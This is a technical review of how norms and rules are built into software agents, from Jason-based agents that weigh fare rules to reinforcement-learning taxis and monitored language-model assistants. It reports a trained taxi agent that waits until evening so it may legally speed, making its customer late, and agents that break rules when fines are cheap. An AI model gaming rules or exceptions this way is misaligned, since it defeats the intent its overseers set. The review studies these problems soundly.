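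Designers of such a system would specify how it gathers preferences, detects conflicts and enforces the limits, rather than each choice it makes. Designing it is difficult because most automated negotiation concerns prices, where the parties can compare offers on a single scale, and there is no obvious scale for comparing a resident's privacy with a disturbed nest. Autili and colleagues have not built the system, and they list open questions about how to prevent manipulation, represent people who cannot take part and keep records that an auditor can follow.

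Negotiation can also produce an unfair agreement. A resident who relies on her nephew for shopping might agree to share her readings because she fears losing his help. An agent that recorded only the outcome would treat this as consent. Autili and colleagues recognise that the negotiation itself raises ethical questions, such as who participates and what information they receive.

This is a strong reason for limits that no negotiation can change. Such limits protect people with little bargaining power and people absent from the negotiation, and they still hold if someone feeds the system false preferences. They are also easier to test than an open-ended process. However, the law changes, so someone must be able to update the limits, but the users and agents whom a limit restrains must not be able to remove it themselves.

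One way to combine the two, based on Juno, would be to let users edit the contexts as they liked while a regulator or manufacturer controlled a list of properties, such as the requirement to evacuate people from a fire. The house would adopt an edit only after the model checker had proved that all the properties still held. This would work for a small set of contexts that change occasionally, but a drone that renegotiated its preferences on every flight might not have time for the proof.

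## Adding norms to agents without modifying the platform

A Moise organisation can deliver an obligation to a Jason agent, but the agent has no general way of deciding whether to obey. Most attempts to add one extend the interpreter, so developers who want it have to adopt a research version of the platform. In 2026, Winikoff and colleagues presented a method that needs only ordinary Jason code. An agent built this way can add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, break the norm knowing the possible consequences, or switch to a plan that the norm does not affect.

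One example is an agent that has to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, use a ride-sharing service, drive if it has a car, or take public transport. Passengers on public transport must have a ticket or pay a fine. The agent's original public-transport plan has no step for buying a ticket, so without the added norm, the agent would unknowingly break this rule.

### From a norm to a goal

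The method starts from ADICO, a format for rules that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. It has five parts:

| Part | Meaning | Ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | whom the norm applies to | passengers |
| Deontic | must, must not or may | must |
| Aim | the action or state concerned | have a valid ticket |
| Condition | when the norm applies | when riding public transport |
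| Or else | what follows a violation | pay a fine |

Winikoff and colleagues leave out "may" because a permission does not constrain the agent. The "or else" part is usually a norm itself, since the passenger must pay the fine or face a further penalty. The series ends with a punishment the authorities can impose by force.

The programmer then turns the norm into a goal with three plans. With simpler labels than in the original, the ticket norm becomes:

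```
+!norm1 : passenger & best(norm1, violate)    <- true.
+!norm1 : passenger & best(norm1, comply)     <- !buy_ticket.
+!norm1 : not passenger & best(norm1, exempt) <- .print("Norm doesn't apply.").
```

The `violate` plan does nothing, so the agent travels without a ticket. The `comply` plan buys one, and the `exempt` plan is for agents that the norm does not cover. The agent uses the `best` test to choose among them.

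For a "must not" norm, the designer puts the forbidden action in the `violate` plan. If the norm bans phone calls on trains, the agent makes the call under `violate` and does nothing under `comply`. A designer who wanted an absolute rule could leave out the `violate` plan, which would have much the same effect as the inviolable flag in SPADE's norms.

### Linking the norm to existing plans

The agent pursues the goal `norm1` only if something in its program posts it. The programmer therefore posts it at the point in the existing plans where the norm starts to apply and the agent can still comply. This can be the start of the public-transport plan if passengers can buy tickets online, but it has to come after the agent arrives at the station if they can buy them only there. For a "must not" norm, the programmer replaces every occurrence of the forbidden action with the norm's goal.

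The simplest way to link the norm to the travel plan is to add a step, `!norm1`, to the plan's body. Jason can also link them without changing the plan, through a "meta-event" that occurs when the agent is about to pursue a particular goal. A separate plan responds to this event by suspending the journey, pursuing `norm1` and then resuming the journey.

This version is easy to get wrong. In the printed code, the travel plan posts the goal `goto(station)`, but the link is triggered by `do(goto(station))`, so it would never run and the agent would board without considering the norm. A failed ticket purchase could also stop the linking plan before it resumes the suspended journey, so the programmer needs to add a failure plan.

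### Valuings and the best option

To choose between plans, the agent needs to know how they differ. A valuing is a short description of what an option costs or achieves, such as "slow" or "sustainable". Valuings are more concrete than values such as social good. The example uses these:

| Option | Speed | Sustainable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | slow | yes | 0 |
| Ride-sharing | fast | no | 3 |
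| Drive | fast | no | 2 |
| Public transport | medium | yes | depends on the norm |
| Buy a ticket | | | 1, for the public good |
| Travel without one | | | 1.5, plus loss of reputation |

The figure of 1.5 is the expected cost of the fine, which reflects its size and the chance of getting caught. Winikoff and colleagues do not require the agent to multiply the two, because people tend not to reason that way.

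The designer defines a relation `pref(V, W)`, meaning that valuing V is preferable to valuing W. An option is best if no other applicable option for the same goal is preferable to it. In Jason, with the variables renamed, this is one rule:

```
best(G, P) :- plan(G, P, C) & C & v(P, V) &
              not ( plan(G, Q, D) & Q \== P & D & v(Q, W) & pref(W, V) ).
```

The belief `plan(G, P, C)` records that plan P serves goal G under context condition C, and `v(P, V)` records P's valuing, V. The rule looks up a valuing for every plan, so the `exempt` plan, which has no consequences, still needs an empty valuing.

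Preferences only have to be free of cycles, since every option in a cycle has another that is preferable to it. They don't have to be numerical or rank every pair of options. When several options are best, the platform's normal selection decides between them, which in Jason depends on the order of plans in the file. The printed program lists the violating plan before the complying one, so the agent breaks the norm when the two are equally good. Reversing their order would make compliance the default.

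### Riding with or without a ticket

The travelling agent prefers faster options, and if it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster than it is. Between options of equal speed, it prefers the cheaper one, after multiplying any spending on the public good by a weight. A weight below 1 represents a willingness to support public services by making that spending count for less.

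If the agent values sustainability, public transport counts as fast, like driving and ride-sharing, while walking counts as medium. The agent chooses public transport because it is the cheapest of the three fast options. With a weight of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, less than the expected fine of 1.5, so the agent buys it. With a weight of 2, the ticket counts as 2, so the agent travels without one.

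Winikoff and colleagues report these choices for an agent that lives too far from work to walk:

| Values sustainability | Situation | Weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | has a car | any | drive |
| no | has no car | any | ride-sharing |
| yes | exempt from the norm | any | public transport, no ticket needed |
| yes | norm applies | 0.5 | public transport with a ticket |
| yes | norm applies | 2 | public transport without a ticket |
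| yes | has a car, and driving is cheaper than usual | 1 | drive |

In the last case, the norm changes the agent's choice of transport. Suppose driving costs 0.5. An agent without the norm would treat public transport as free and take the train. A norm-aware agent adds the valuings of the norm's plans to those of the public-transport plan. The train now costs 1 with a ticket or 1.5 without, so the agent drives.

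Oddly, a fare rule can lead an agent that values sustainability to choose a car. This happens because the preferences represent sustainability only by treating the train as faster. Once the speeds are equal, the agent picks the cheaper option, however small the saving. A designer who wanted a stronger commitment to sustainability would have to weigh it against cost as well.

Reputation does not affect the agent's choices, however much the agent values it. It appears among the valuings for travelling without a ticket, but the printed preference rules compare only speed and cost.

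### Changing the norms

Winikoff and colleagues argue that the method is usable because a change to a norm affects only a small part of the program. For example, a transport company might let children under five travel free, and people over 65 outside peak hours. The programmer then only redefines who counts as a paying passenger:

```
passenger :- age(N) & N >= 5 & (N < 65 | peak).
```

This rule has the usual problem with missing information. If the agent has no belief about its age, `passenger` does not hold, so the agent concludes that it is exempt.

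Concession tickets need a new norm with four plans, because there are two ways to break it: travelling with no ticket, and travelling on a concession ticket without the card that entitles the passenger to it. The programmer also has to adjust the link and exclude concession holders from `passenger`, but the travel plans stay the same.

In another example, an agent is allowed to work from home only three days a week. It usually goes to the office when staying at home would break this norm. If the journey fails and the agent is running late for a meeting, it works from home anyway, because its designer ranked punctuality above the norm. These examples show that the method's developers can make such changes easily, but they did not test whether other programmers can.

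### An earlier method based on values

The idea of using values to guide agents on an unmodified Jason platform goes back to 2017, when Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, described a care robot that chooses meals for an elderly person. It has no norms. Each value, such as health or wealth, has a target and a current level, and the level falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The robot chooses the course of action that minimises this total:

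```
sum over all values v of   salience(v) * max(target(v) - level(v), 0)^2
```

Salience is how important a value is in the situation, and the level is what the robot expects it to be after the meal. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones. A level above its target brings no further benefit.

Before the program runs, a preprocessor translates the agent's goals and plans into constraints. When the agent needs a meal, an external solver picks a combination of plans, and an extra test in each plan's context condition makes Jason follow the solver's choice. Because the translation happens in advance, the plans cannot change while the agent runs. The solver took about 0.23 seconds to solve the meal problem, which had 194 variables and 370 constraints.

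The solver considers the whole course of action, so an early choice can depend on later ones. Choosing the local pizzeria, for instance, means that the robot's user can walk there in good weather, which is good for their health. In one test all the targets were 100 and all four values were equally salient. The current levels were 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The meals had these effects, and the last column gives the totals that follow from the formula:

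| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza, but the frozen meal is much better by their own formula. The pizza's only advantage is in desire, which is already above its target, so either the reported choice or one of the printed numbers must be wrong. Anyone who reuses the example should recalculate it first.

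The falling levels give the robot a kind of memory. After a week of pizza, the shortfall in health would be large, and the robot would have more reason to serve something else. The travelling agent's preferences, by contrast, don't depend on its past choices. If it travels without a ticket on Monday, it will do the same every day until its costs or beliefs change.

### Languages that change the interpreter

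Several earlier languages changed the reasoning cycle so that agents could weigh norms against their own goals. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a language for agents that do not have time to carry out all their plans. In its example, an agent has agreed to review papers for a conference when a family emergency comes up. The agent schedules its plans in order of priority and drops those it cannot finish in time. If it drops a review, it accepts the sanction, which may be blacklisting by the conference.

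In N-2APL, as in Ethan, one high-priority concern outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. This keeps scheduling fast, with running time that grows with the square of the number of plans. Finding the schedule with the greatest total benefit is NP-complete, which Alechina and colleagues consider too slow for an agent that has to act. The faster method can miss good schedules. For example, it may keep one plan when dropping it would make room for two others of the same priority. It also requires the programmer to know in advance how long each plan will take.

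*Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) presents N-Jason, which adds similar scheduling to Jason. N-Jason also lets an agent respond to an obligation that its programmer never anticipated, if one of the agent's existing plans fits. Winikoff and colleagues' method cannot do this, because a programmer has to write the plans for each norm beforehand. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that N-Jason's flexibility means the agent's behaviour may surprise its programmer.

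The architecture in *NBDI* (Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, 2011) adds up how much fulfilling a norm would help the agent achieve its desires, and does the same for breaking it. In the paper's rescue scenario, one norm forbids evacuating aid workers in bad weather, and rescuers who break it must return some of their helicopters. But the procedure as printed counts an obligation imposed as a punishment only if the agent already wants to do what it requires, and then counts it as a benefit. Under this procedure, losing the helicopters never counts against breaking the norm, so an agent that wants to evacuate the workers will do so in any weather.

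The ν-BDI architecture of 2015 simulates plans before choosing one. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, illustrates this with a flood in area 1. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, and another requires emergency services to come from nearby. Area 2 is not marked as unsafe when the agent selects its plan, but the plan's first step, isolating area 1, makes area 2 unsafe before the evacuation starts. The agent detects this by simulating the plan. Of the six options, only evacuating people to area 3 and sending help from area 4 satisfies both norms.

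Meneguzzi and colleagues rank the options by adding a fixed amount for each norm a plan fulfils and subtracting a fixed amount for each one it violates. Under this formula, sending people into danger counts as no worse than sending an ambulance from too far away. They present the formula as a simplification, and a designer could give each norm its own weight.

Winikoff and colleagues compare these languages with their own method as follows:

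| System | Adds steps to comply | Can break norms on purpose | Considers norms when choosing plans | Works on an unmodified platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| N-2APL | no | yes | no | no |
| N-Jason | no | yes | yes | no |
| ν-BDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| The 2026 method | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The "no" entries for adding steps seem to depend on a narrow reading. N-2APL turns each obligation into a goal with a deadline, so an N-2APL agent could well buy a ticket because a norm required it. However, it would buy the ticket as a separate task, without linking it to the right point in its journey.

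### Look-ahead, links and running time

BDI platforms do not predict the results of a plan before they select it. Because Winikoff and colleagues' method leaves the platform unmodified, it has difficulty with norms that forbid a state, such as being on a train without a ticket. They suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state, in this case boarding without a ticket. This often works, but the two norms are not equivalent, because a passenger could board with a valid ticket that expires halfway through the journey.

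The difference could matter more for the home-care agent. Suppose the resident does not want her nephew to know her blood pressure. A norm against sending him the readings would still let the agent send them to a neighbour who passes everything on to him. To prevent this, the agent would have to predict what the neighbour will do. ν-BDI can check forbidden states, but the programmer must describe the effects of every action, and it assumes that actions always succeed.

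Descriptions of this kind could also help the programmer place the links, which is currently done by hand. A tool could use them to search the plans for actions that might violate a norm. Winikoff and colleagues are not sure that this would justify the extra work of describing the actions. Without such a tool, the programmer can overlook a missing link as easily as a missing consent condition.

They did not measure how much the method slows an agent down, but propose building a larger system to find out. Each plan must pass the `best` test, which compares it with the alternatives, so a goal with *n* applicable plans can require up to *n*(*n* − 1) comparisons. The four ways of getting to work require at most 12, but an agent with many goals would repeat such comparisons throughout the day. Morgan and Wyner examined 57 works on reasoning with values in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*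 and found that complexity was the limitation mentioned most often.

The program also stores a copy of each plan's context condition among the agent's beliefs. If a programmer changes the plan but not the copy, `best` will test the old condition. Generating the copies automatically before each run avoids this, as does using Jason's built-in facility for inspecting plans. Handling norms that arrive while the agent is running remains future work, since the agent would have to acquire new plans for them.

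Designers can use the method on other platforms too. In an extension of the SARL language, context conditions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent selects the plan with the highest number. A designer who can convert valuings into numbers therefore doesn't need a `best` rule. JACK, a commercial platform, allows one plan to select between others.

### Breaking a norm because the fine is low

The agent with a weight of 2 travels without a ticket because it expects the fine to cost it less than the ticket. It is doubtful whether this is ethical reasoning. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, distinguish what someone prudentially ought to do from what they morally ought to do. The agent's reasoning seems to be prudential, since it compares two costs to itself. The valuings do not include the transport company's loss.

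The agent's compliance may be no more ethical than its violation. An agent with no special regard for the public good has a weight of 1, and it buys a ticket too, because 1 is less than 1.5. The published example therefore does not separate public-spirited agents from selfish ones. Lower expected fines do:

| Expected fine | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | buys a ticket | buys a ticket | travels without |
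| 0.7 | buys a ticket | travels without | travels without |
| 0.4 | travels without | travels without | travels without |

At 0.7, only the agent that wants to support public transport pays. At 0.4, that agent stops too. Its regard for the public good has the same effect as a discount on the ticket, so it would start dodging fares if the company employed too few inspectors. A person who bought tickets on principle would keep buying them. N-2APL shares this feature by design. Alechina and colleagues state that its agents act to avoid sanctions rather than to meet obligations.

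This would be a serious fault in a home-care agent. If the norm on consent ended "or else the manufacturer pays a fine", the agent would have less reason to protect the resident's privacy whenever a breach was unlikely to be discovered.

Bench-Capon and Modgil make a good case in *When and How to Violate Norms* that agents must be able to violate norms when appropriate, because they will meet situations that nobody expected. They consider it inadequate to make forbidden actions unavailable or to give agents principles they have to follow. For example, someone taking an injured child to hospital should board the train without a ticket rather than miss it while queuing for one. An agent can make that choice only if it can represent the violation as an option and compare the consequences. Winikoff and colleagues mention people who broke COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their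 families.

But this reply does not justify every violation an agent might choose. Morgan and Wyner accept that agents may need to break norms, and also report the view that personal preferences should not be all that matters. The method can support a justified violation or a selfish one, depending on the valuings and preferences the designer supplies.

A designer could make violations depend on harm to others by adding harm as a valuing and comparing it first:

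```
pref(A, B) :- harm(A, HA) & harm(B, HB) & HA < HB.
```

The existing rules for speed and cost would then have to apply only when the harms were equal. Otherwise the agent could prefer one option for its speed and the other for its lack of harm, a cycle that would leave it with no best option. For norms that protect other people, the designer could also replace the fine in the valuing with the harm the violation causes. The home-care agent would then compare the loss of privacy with the danger to a resident who has collapsed, and the chance of getting caught would not affect its choice.

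## Rule layers around learned and language-model agents

The method of Winikoff and colleagues works because an agent's plans are readable text to which a programmer can add a norm. A trained agent has no such plans; its behaviour depends on numbers that a learning algorithm adjusted over many trials, and a programmer cannot identify which ones make it send a reading or buy a ticket. A designer can still apply rules to the agent, either by using them to reward or penalise its behaviour during training or by checking each action against them before it takes effect.

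Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, mainly uses rules during training. The design, π-NoCCHIO, combines three earlier ones: AJAR, in which judges turn moral arguments into rewards; Jiminy, which settles disagreements between stakeholders; and a learning agent by Neufeld that counts violations separately from rewards.

### Judges that produce rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate `Q(s, a)` of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent corrects the estimate after every step:

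```
Q(s,a) := Q(s,a) + α * ( r + γ * max Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) )
```

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s'* is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available in *s'*. The learning rate α determines how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

The simplest way to include ethics is to make it part of *r*. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes how this works in the smart-grid simulation mentioned earlier, where agents learn to distribute energy. The judges are cut-down versions of the BDI agents that Cointe and colleagues designed, and each is responsible for one moral value. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, suggest that such judges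 could represent regulators and other people who are not AI experts. One rule of a judge for environmental sustainability is:

```
valueSupport(buy_energy(X), "promote_grid_autonomy") :- X <= 100.
```

Buying up to 100 watts from the national grid therefore counts as moral. A matching rule makes buying more than that immoral. An action has several parts, such as buying energy and storing it, and each judge classifies every part as moral, immoral or neutral. The judge's score is the number of moral parts divided by the number of moral and immoral parts together, or 0.5 if all parts are neutral. The reward is the average over the judges. In one example, two judges assess an action with three parts:

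| Judge | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | moral | neutral | neutral | 1 |
| Second | immoral | immoral | moral | 0.33 |

The reward is 0.67. An action that both judges considered neutral throughout would get 0.5, so the agent would learn to prefer the action with two immoral parts. Averaging lets a good result on one value offset a bad result on another, whether or not the designer wants this.

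*AJAR* (2023) applies the same idea to energy distribution, but its judges use arguments instead of rules. For example, "low gas emissions" is an argument for an action and "high gas emissions" is an argument against it. A third argument, that the agent seldom uses the equipment, attacks the second. The judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards the arguments that these attack, and repeats this with the remaining ones until nothing changes. It can then calculate a score from the accepted arguments for and against the action, as before, although the developer can supply a different function, according to AJAR's code documentation.

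AJAR combines the judges' scores with the reward for the agent's ordinary task. Alcaraz, who helped develop it, considers trading one off against the other acceptable for moral values but not for norms, because an agent has to comply with a norm even when breaking it would benefit the agent.

### Settling disagreements with Jiminy

AJAR's judges work separately, so an argument known to one cannot change another's verdict. Liao and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, bring the arguments together. In their smart-home example, the stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. People cannot debate every decision while the house waits, so each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules that produces the arguments this stakeholder would make. Jiminy then has three ways of resolving a conflict:

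1. It works out which arguments defeat which others. This may be enough.
2. If not, it combines the stakeholders' norms, in case their joint knowledge resolves the conflict.
3. If that also fails, further rules determine which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context.

Jiminy recommends actions before the agent acts. Alcaraz sees several difficulties with using it to supervise a learning agent. Its reasoning must run in real time on the device, and Jiminy cannot learn from the results of its own advice. The avatars must also be stored in the product, where other people could read or alter them. A manufacturer that did not want to reveal how its product works might leave relevant arguments out of its avatar.

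### One action from state to reward

π-NoCCHIO keeps the avatars but consults them after each action, during training. Suppose that a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road at 16:23. Two norms apply in its environment: it must not speed, and it must not stop on the road. The avatars represent the taxi company and law enforcement.

1. The judge receives the new state, including the taxi's speed, its location and the time.
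2. It derives facts from these data, such as that the taxi is in service and that a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces.
3. Each avatar turns the facts into arguments. The company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which would normally excuse a short stop. The law-enforcement avatar argues that there is parking nearby.
4. For each norm, the judge combines the avatars' arguments into one graph. In the graph for stopping, the parking argument defeats the taxi argument, so nothing is left to defeat the norm.
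5. The taxi has therefore violated the norm on stopping, and the judge returns −1. It returns 0 for speeding because the taxi is not moving.
6. The learning agent receives the reward for its task and, separately, the total of −1 for violations.

If the avatars' arguments attack each other and neither side wins, a preference order over the stakeholders settles the conflict. If the norm's status is still unclear, the judge treats the norm as defeated, which gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. A designer who wanted a more cautious agent would have to reverse this default.

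The learning agent keeps two estimates for each action, one for future reward and one for future violations. It first keeps only the actions with the best estimate for violations, and then picks the one with the highest reward. In another example, the taxi is approaching a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
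| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

It drives to the parking space at 50 km/h, although stopping immediately would earn more.

The estimates also reflect probability, which Ethan's labels did not. If an action leads to a violation in one trial out of ten, its estimate settles near −0.1.

After training, the manufacturer can remove the avatars from the taxi, which protects the stakeholders' private information. Investigators can reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied. But without the avatars, the taxi contains only estimates of how many violations to expect, and no norms. Tolmeijer and colleagues look for normative premises in an agent's program or reasoning, and by that test it would be hard to call the deployed taxi explicitly ethical.

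### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested the design on a 10-by-10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. The taxi had to collect one of two passengers and deliver them to a building. One passenger stood on the road and the other at a parking space, where a pickup carried a 5-point penalty for the extra time. The rules forbade driving on the pavement, and they forbade speeding and stopping on the road with some exceptions. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop processor.

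| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 77 points without a violation, out of a possible 79 |
| B | no cost for waiting before the pickup; a bonus for the pickup | 140.5 points without a violation, the maximum |
| C | a 10% chance that an operator enforces the speed limit despite an exception | the agent complied, including when the operator intervened |
| D | a short cut over the pavement | the strict agent kept to the road; a more tolerant one took the short cut |

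In version A, the agent lost two points because it could not tell from its view of the state exactly when the morning ban on stopping for passengers would end. In version C, the agent could respond to the operator's interventions because its training had included them. It could not follow an entirely new norm without more training.

The result for version B is less reassuring than its score. The taxi may exceed the speed limit when its customer is late, and a customer in the taxi counts as late once it is evening. The agent learned to wait for evening instead of hurrying to the customer, so that it would be allowed to speed. It broke no norm, but it made the customer late in order to use an exception meant for late customers. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and proposes ways to limit it. Alcaraz argues that writing the norms more carefully is not enough, because conceptual flaws in software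 have often gone unnoticed. Learning makes the problem worse, since the agent tries millions of actions and keeps those that earn reward.

These tests show that an agent can learn a task and a small set of norms together. They compare only two versions of the same agent, and include neither a baseline trained without norms nor an agent that filters its actions. They therefore do not show how much reward the agent loses by following the norms, or whether a simpler design would have done as well.

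### How strict the agent should be

The tolerant agent in version D does not insist on the best estimate for violations. It accepts any action within a margin δ of the best, and then picks the one with the highest reward. Alcaraz gives this example:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

A strict agent chooses *a*. With a margin of 0.3, the agent also considers *c* and chooses it for its higher reward. The margin also helps when training stops early, which can leave a difference of 0.001 between two estimates that should be equal. A strict agent would reject one of the actions because of that difference alone.

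Version D used a margin of 1, which Alcaraz describes as tolerating one violation. However, the agent applies the margin at every decision without counting past violations, so on a longer journey with many short cuts, it could take all of them. To allow only one violation per journey, a designer would have to include the number of past violations in the state.

*Normative Profiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Ceci and Bianculli, 2026) replaces the single margin with two settings, "reluctance" and "prudence". In four test scenarios, changing these settings shifted an agent between prioritizing its task and prioritizing the norms.

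### A rule in the reward and a rule before the action

There are three main ways to combine a rule with a trained agent. If *R* is the expected reward and *V* the expected number of violations, now counted as a positive number, they are:

```
penalty in the reward:    maximise R - penalty * V
separate estimate:        minimise V, then maximise R among what is left
check before the action:  maximise R among the actions the rules allow now
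```

With a penalty, the agent can still choose to break the rule and accept the penalty, as the SPADE taxi driver did by jumping the queue. Raising the penalty helps only if no reward outweighs it. Alcaraz therefore advises against penalties and keeps the two estimates separate.

The agent still has to learn a separate estimate, and it breaks rules while learning. During training, the taxi took a random action at least 10% of the time, which is harmless on a grid but would be dangerous on a street. The estimates may also be wrong in situations that the agent rarely encountered. Discounting adds another risk because it gives less weight to violations further in the future. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in tasks of limited length, but lists a factor of 0.99 for the experiments. If that factor applied to violations, one 50 steps away would count as 0.61 of a violation, and the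 agent would prefer breaking a rule later to breaking it now.

Because a check before each action does not depend on what the agent has learned, it can block a forbidden action the first time the agent tries it, and a new rule takes effect immediately. At EMAS in 2026, Islam, Yao and colleagues presented a BDI agent that supervises a trained controller for water pumps. They wanted to avoid retraining the controller whenever the permitted water levels changed, for instance with the seasons. In preliminary tests, the supervised controller kept to the limits better than the controller alone, at a similar cost. The limits concern safety, but an ethical rule could work the same way.

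However, such a check usually considers only the next action. A taxi might legally turn into a narrow street where it will then have to stop illegally on the road. An agent that has learned to expect the violation can avoid the street, but a check based only on the current rules will allow the turn. Alcaraz makes a related criticism of an earlier design by Neufeld and colleagues, which offers a learning agent only legal actions. When no action is legal, the agent has to take an illegal one without having learned which leads to the fewest violations.

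A designer could both use violations in training to give the agent foresight and run a check in operation to catch its mistakes. The manufacturer would then have to keep at least some of the rules in the product and could no longer remove all the avatars.

### Obligations that call on separate modules

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) keeps explicit reasoning in the agent after training. Dargasz objects that numerical rewards tend to commit a designer to judging actions only by their consequences, although philosophers do not agree on any one ethical theory. Dargasz instead proposes a "reason-based" agent, which derives its obligations from the morally relevant facts.

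In the example, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, and others may have fallen into the water, where they will drown unless it rescues them. Its reasoning unit has two rules, which allow exceptions, and possibly an order of priority:

```
rule 1:    person in the water   ->  rescue that person
rule 2:    person on the bridge  ->  do not push that person off
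priority:  rule 1 before rule 2
```

The priority matters only when the robot cannot fulfil both obligations. The reasoning unit then passes each obligation to a module that can enforce it. A "shield" can enforce rule 2 by blocking any movement that would push someone off, while a neural network that has learned to carry out rescues enforces rule 1. This division makes sense because blocking actions can enforce a prohibition but cannot get anyone out of the water. π-NoCCHIO, by contrast, handles obligations and prohibitions the same way, by minimising violations.

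The robot learns its rules from feedback. If it continues its delivery while someone is drowning, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds rule 1. It can learn priorities the same way. Like the customer-service monitor that learned from labelled replies, the robot ends up with rules that people can read and correct.

Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, where it learned reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations that followed from them. The moral judge in these tests was a rule-based program, so the tests show that the prototype can recover rules someone has already written, not that it could learn from people who disagree or change their minds.

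The priority order has the same limitation as Ethan's ranks. Dargasz writes that a robot that put rescue first, and pushed someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, would arguably be reasoning soundly. Yet the person it pushed would also drown unless rescued. The two rules don't account for how many people are in danger or how likely a rescue is to succeed, so the robot cannot determine whether pushing someone in would save anyone overall. Dargasz discusses this as a criticism of the approach.

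### A heating agent that accounts for its mistakes

Language models can also revise an agent's behaviour after something has gone wrong. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) suggests using them to debate what happened, judge it and find a remedy, because these tasks may be closer to creative work than to a search for the best solution. It also calls for research on reducing hallucinations, the false statements these models sometimes make.

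At EMAS in 2026, Andrei Ciortea and Stephen Cranefield presented early work on a JaCaMo system of this kind. Its agents start with skills written by developers. When an outcome is unsatisfactory, one agent asks those responsible to account for it in ordinary language. A language model evaluates the account, gives feedback and uses it to update the skills.

In the experiment, an agent wastes energy by heating a room with a tilted window. In a harder version, a person has left the window open on purpose so that a bird can fly out, and gives an account too. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model, the agent learned the right behaviour at these rates:

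| Behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Check the window and close it before heating | 90% |
| Close the window during heating | 90% |
| Leave it open for the bird and delay or stop the heating: "prescriptive" cases | 80% |
| The same: "corrective" cases | 40% |
| Resume heating after the person closes the window | 40% |

Apparently, a case is prescriptive if the agent adapts before it starts heating and corrective if it is already heating.

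Closing the window was the right behavior to learn in the first version, but it would trap the bird in the second. The agent can't determine from its sensors what the person intended, so it has to ask. The robot that blocked a resident's path to a hot oven should have done the same. Even with the explanation, the agent learned to respect the person's intention in fewer than half of the corrective cases.

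Ciortea and Cranefield call the experiments preliminary. All the rates are multiples of ten, so each case may have had as few as ten runs, in which case the difference between 90% and 80% is a single run. More recent models may do better than Opus 4.5. Whatever the success rate, a developer would want to test each revised skill against fixed limits before the agent uses it. A revised skill could solve the original problem but create a worse one, for example by leaving a frail resident in the cold to save energy.

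### The Alignment Flywheel

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, check each proposed action before it takes effect and make the check easy to update. Their main example is a hospital assistant, built on a generative model, that drafts messages to patients. The design has three parts that work together at run time:

- The proposer produces a candidate action or message. It can be any agent, including a language model.
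- The safety oracle gives the candidate a safety score and states how uncertain it is about the score. The hospital's governance system adds a second measure of uncertainty, which is high when reviewers have examined few cases of that kind.
- The enforcement layer decides what happens to the candidate.

The basic policy is:

```
if either uncertainty is too high:  hold the action and send it for review
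otherwise, if the score is unsafe:  block it
otherwise:                          allow it
```

Suppose a patient reports dizziness after starting a new medicine, and the assistant drafts a reassuring reply without clinical review. If reviewers have seldom examined such advice, the enforcement layer holds the reply even if the oracle rates it as safe. The layer can also request a revised version from the proposer. If the oracle takes too long to respond, the layer blocks high-risk actions but may allow low-risk ones if it records them and refers them for review. Cardoso and colleagues' arbiter, by contrast, would wait forever for a missing response.

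Outside this loop, people or software agents look for unsafe candidates that the oracle rates as safe. Others compare these with the written norms, group similar failures and prepare a correction. After regression tests, the correction goes out as a signed update with a version number. If it causes trouble, the hospital can return to the previous version. The signature shows who issued the update, which the issuer field in SPADE's norms cannot prove. The proposer stays the same, so the hospital can fix one kind of bad advice without retraining a language model.

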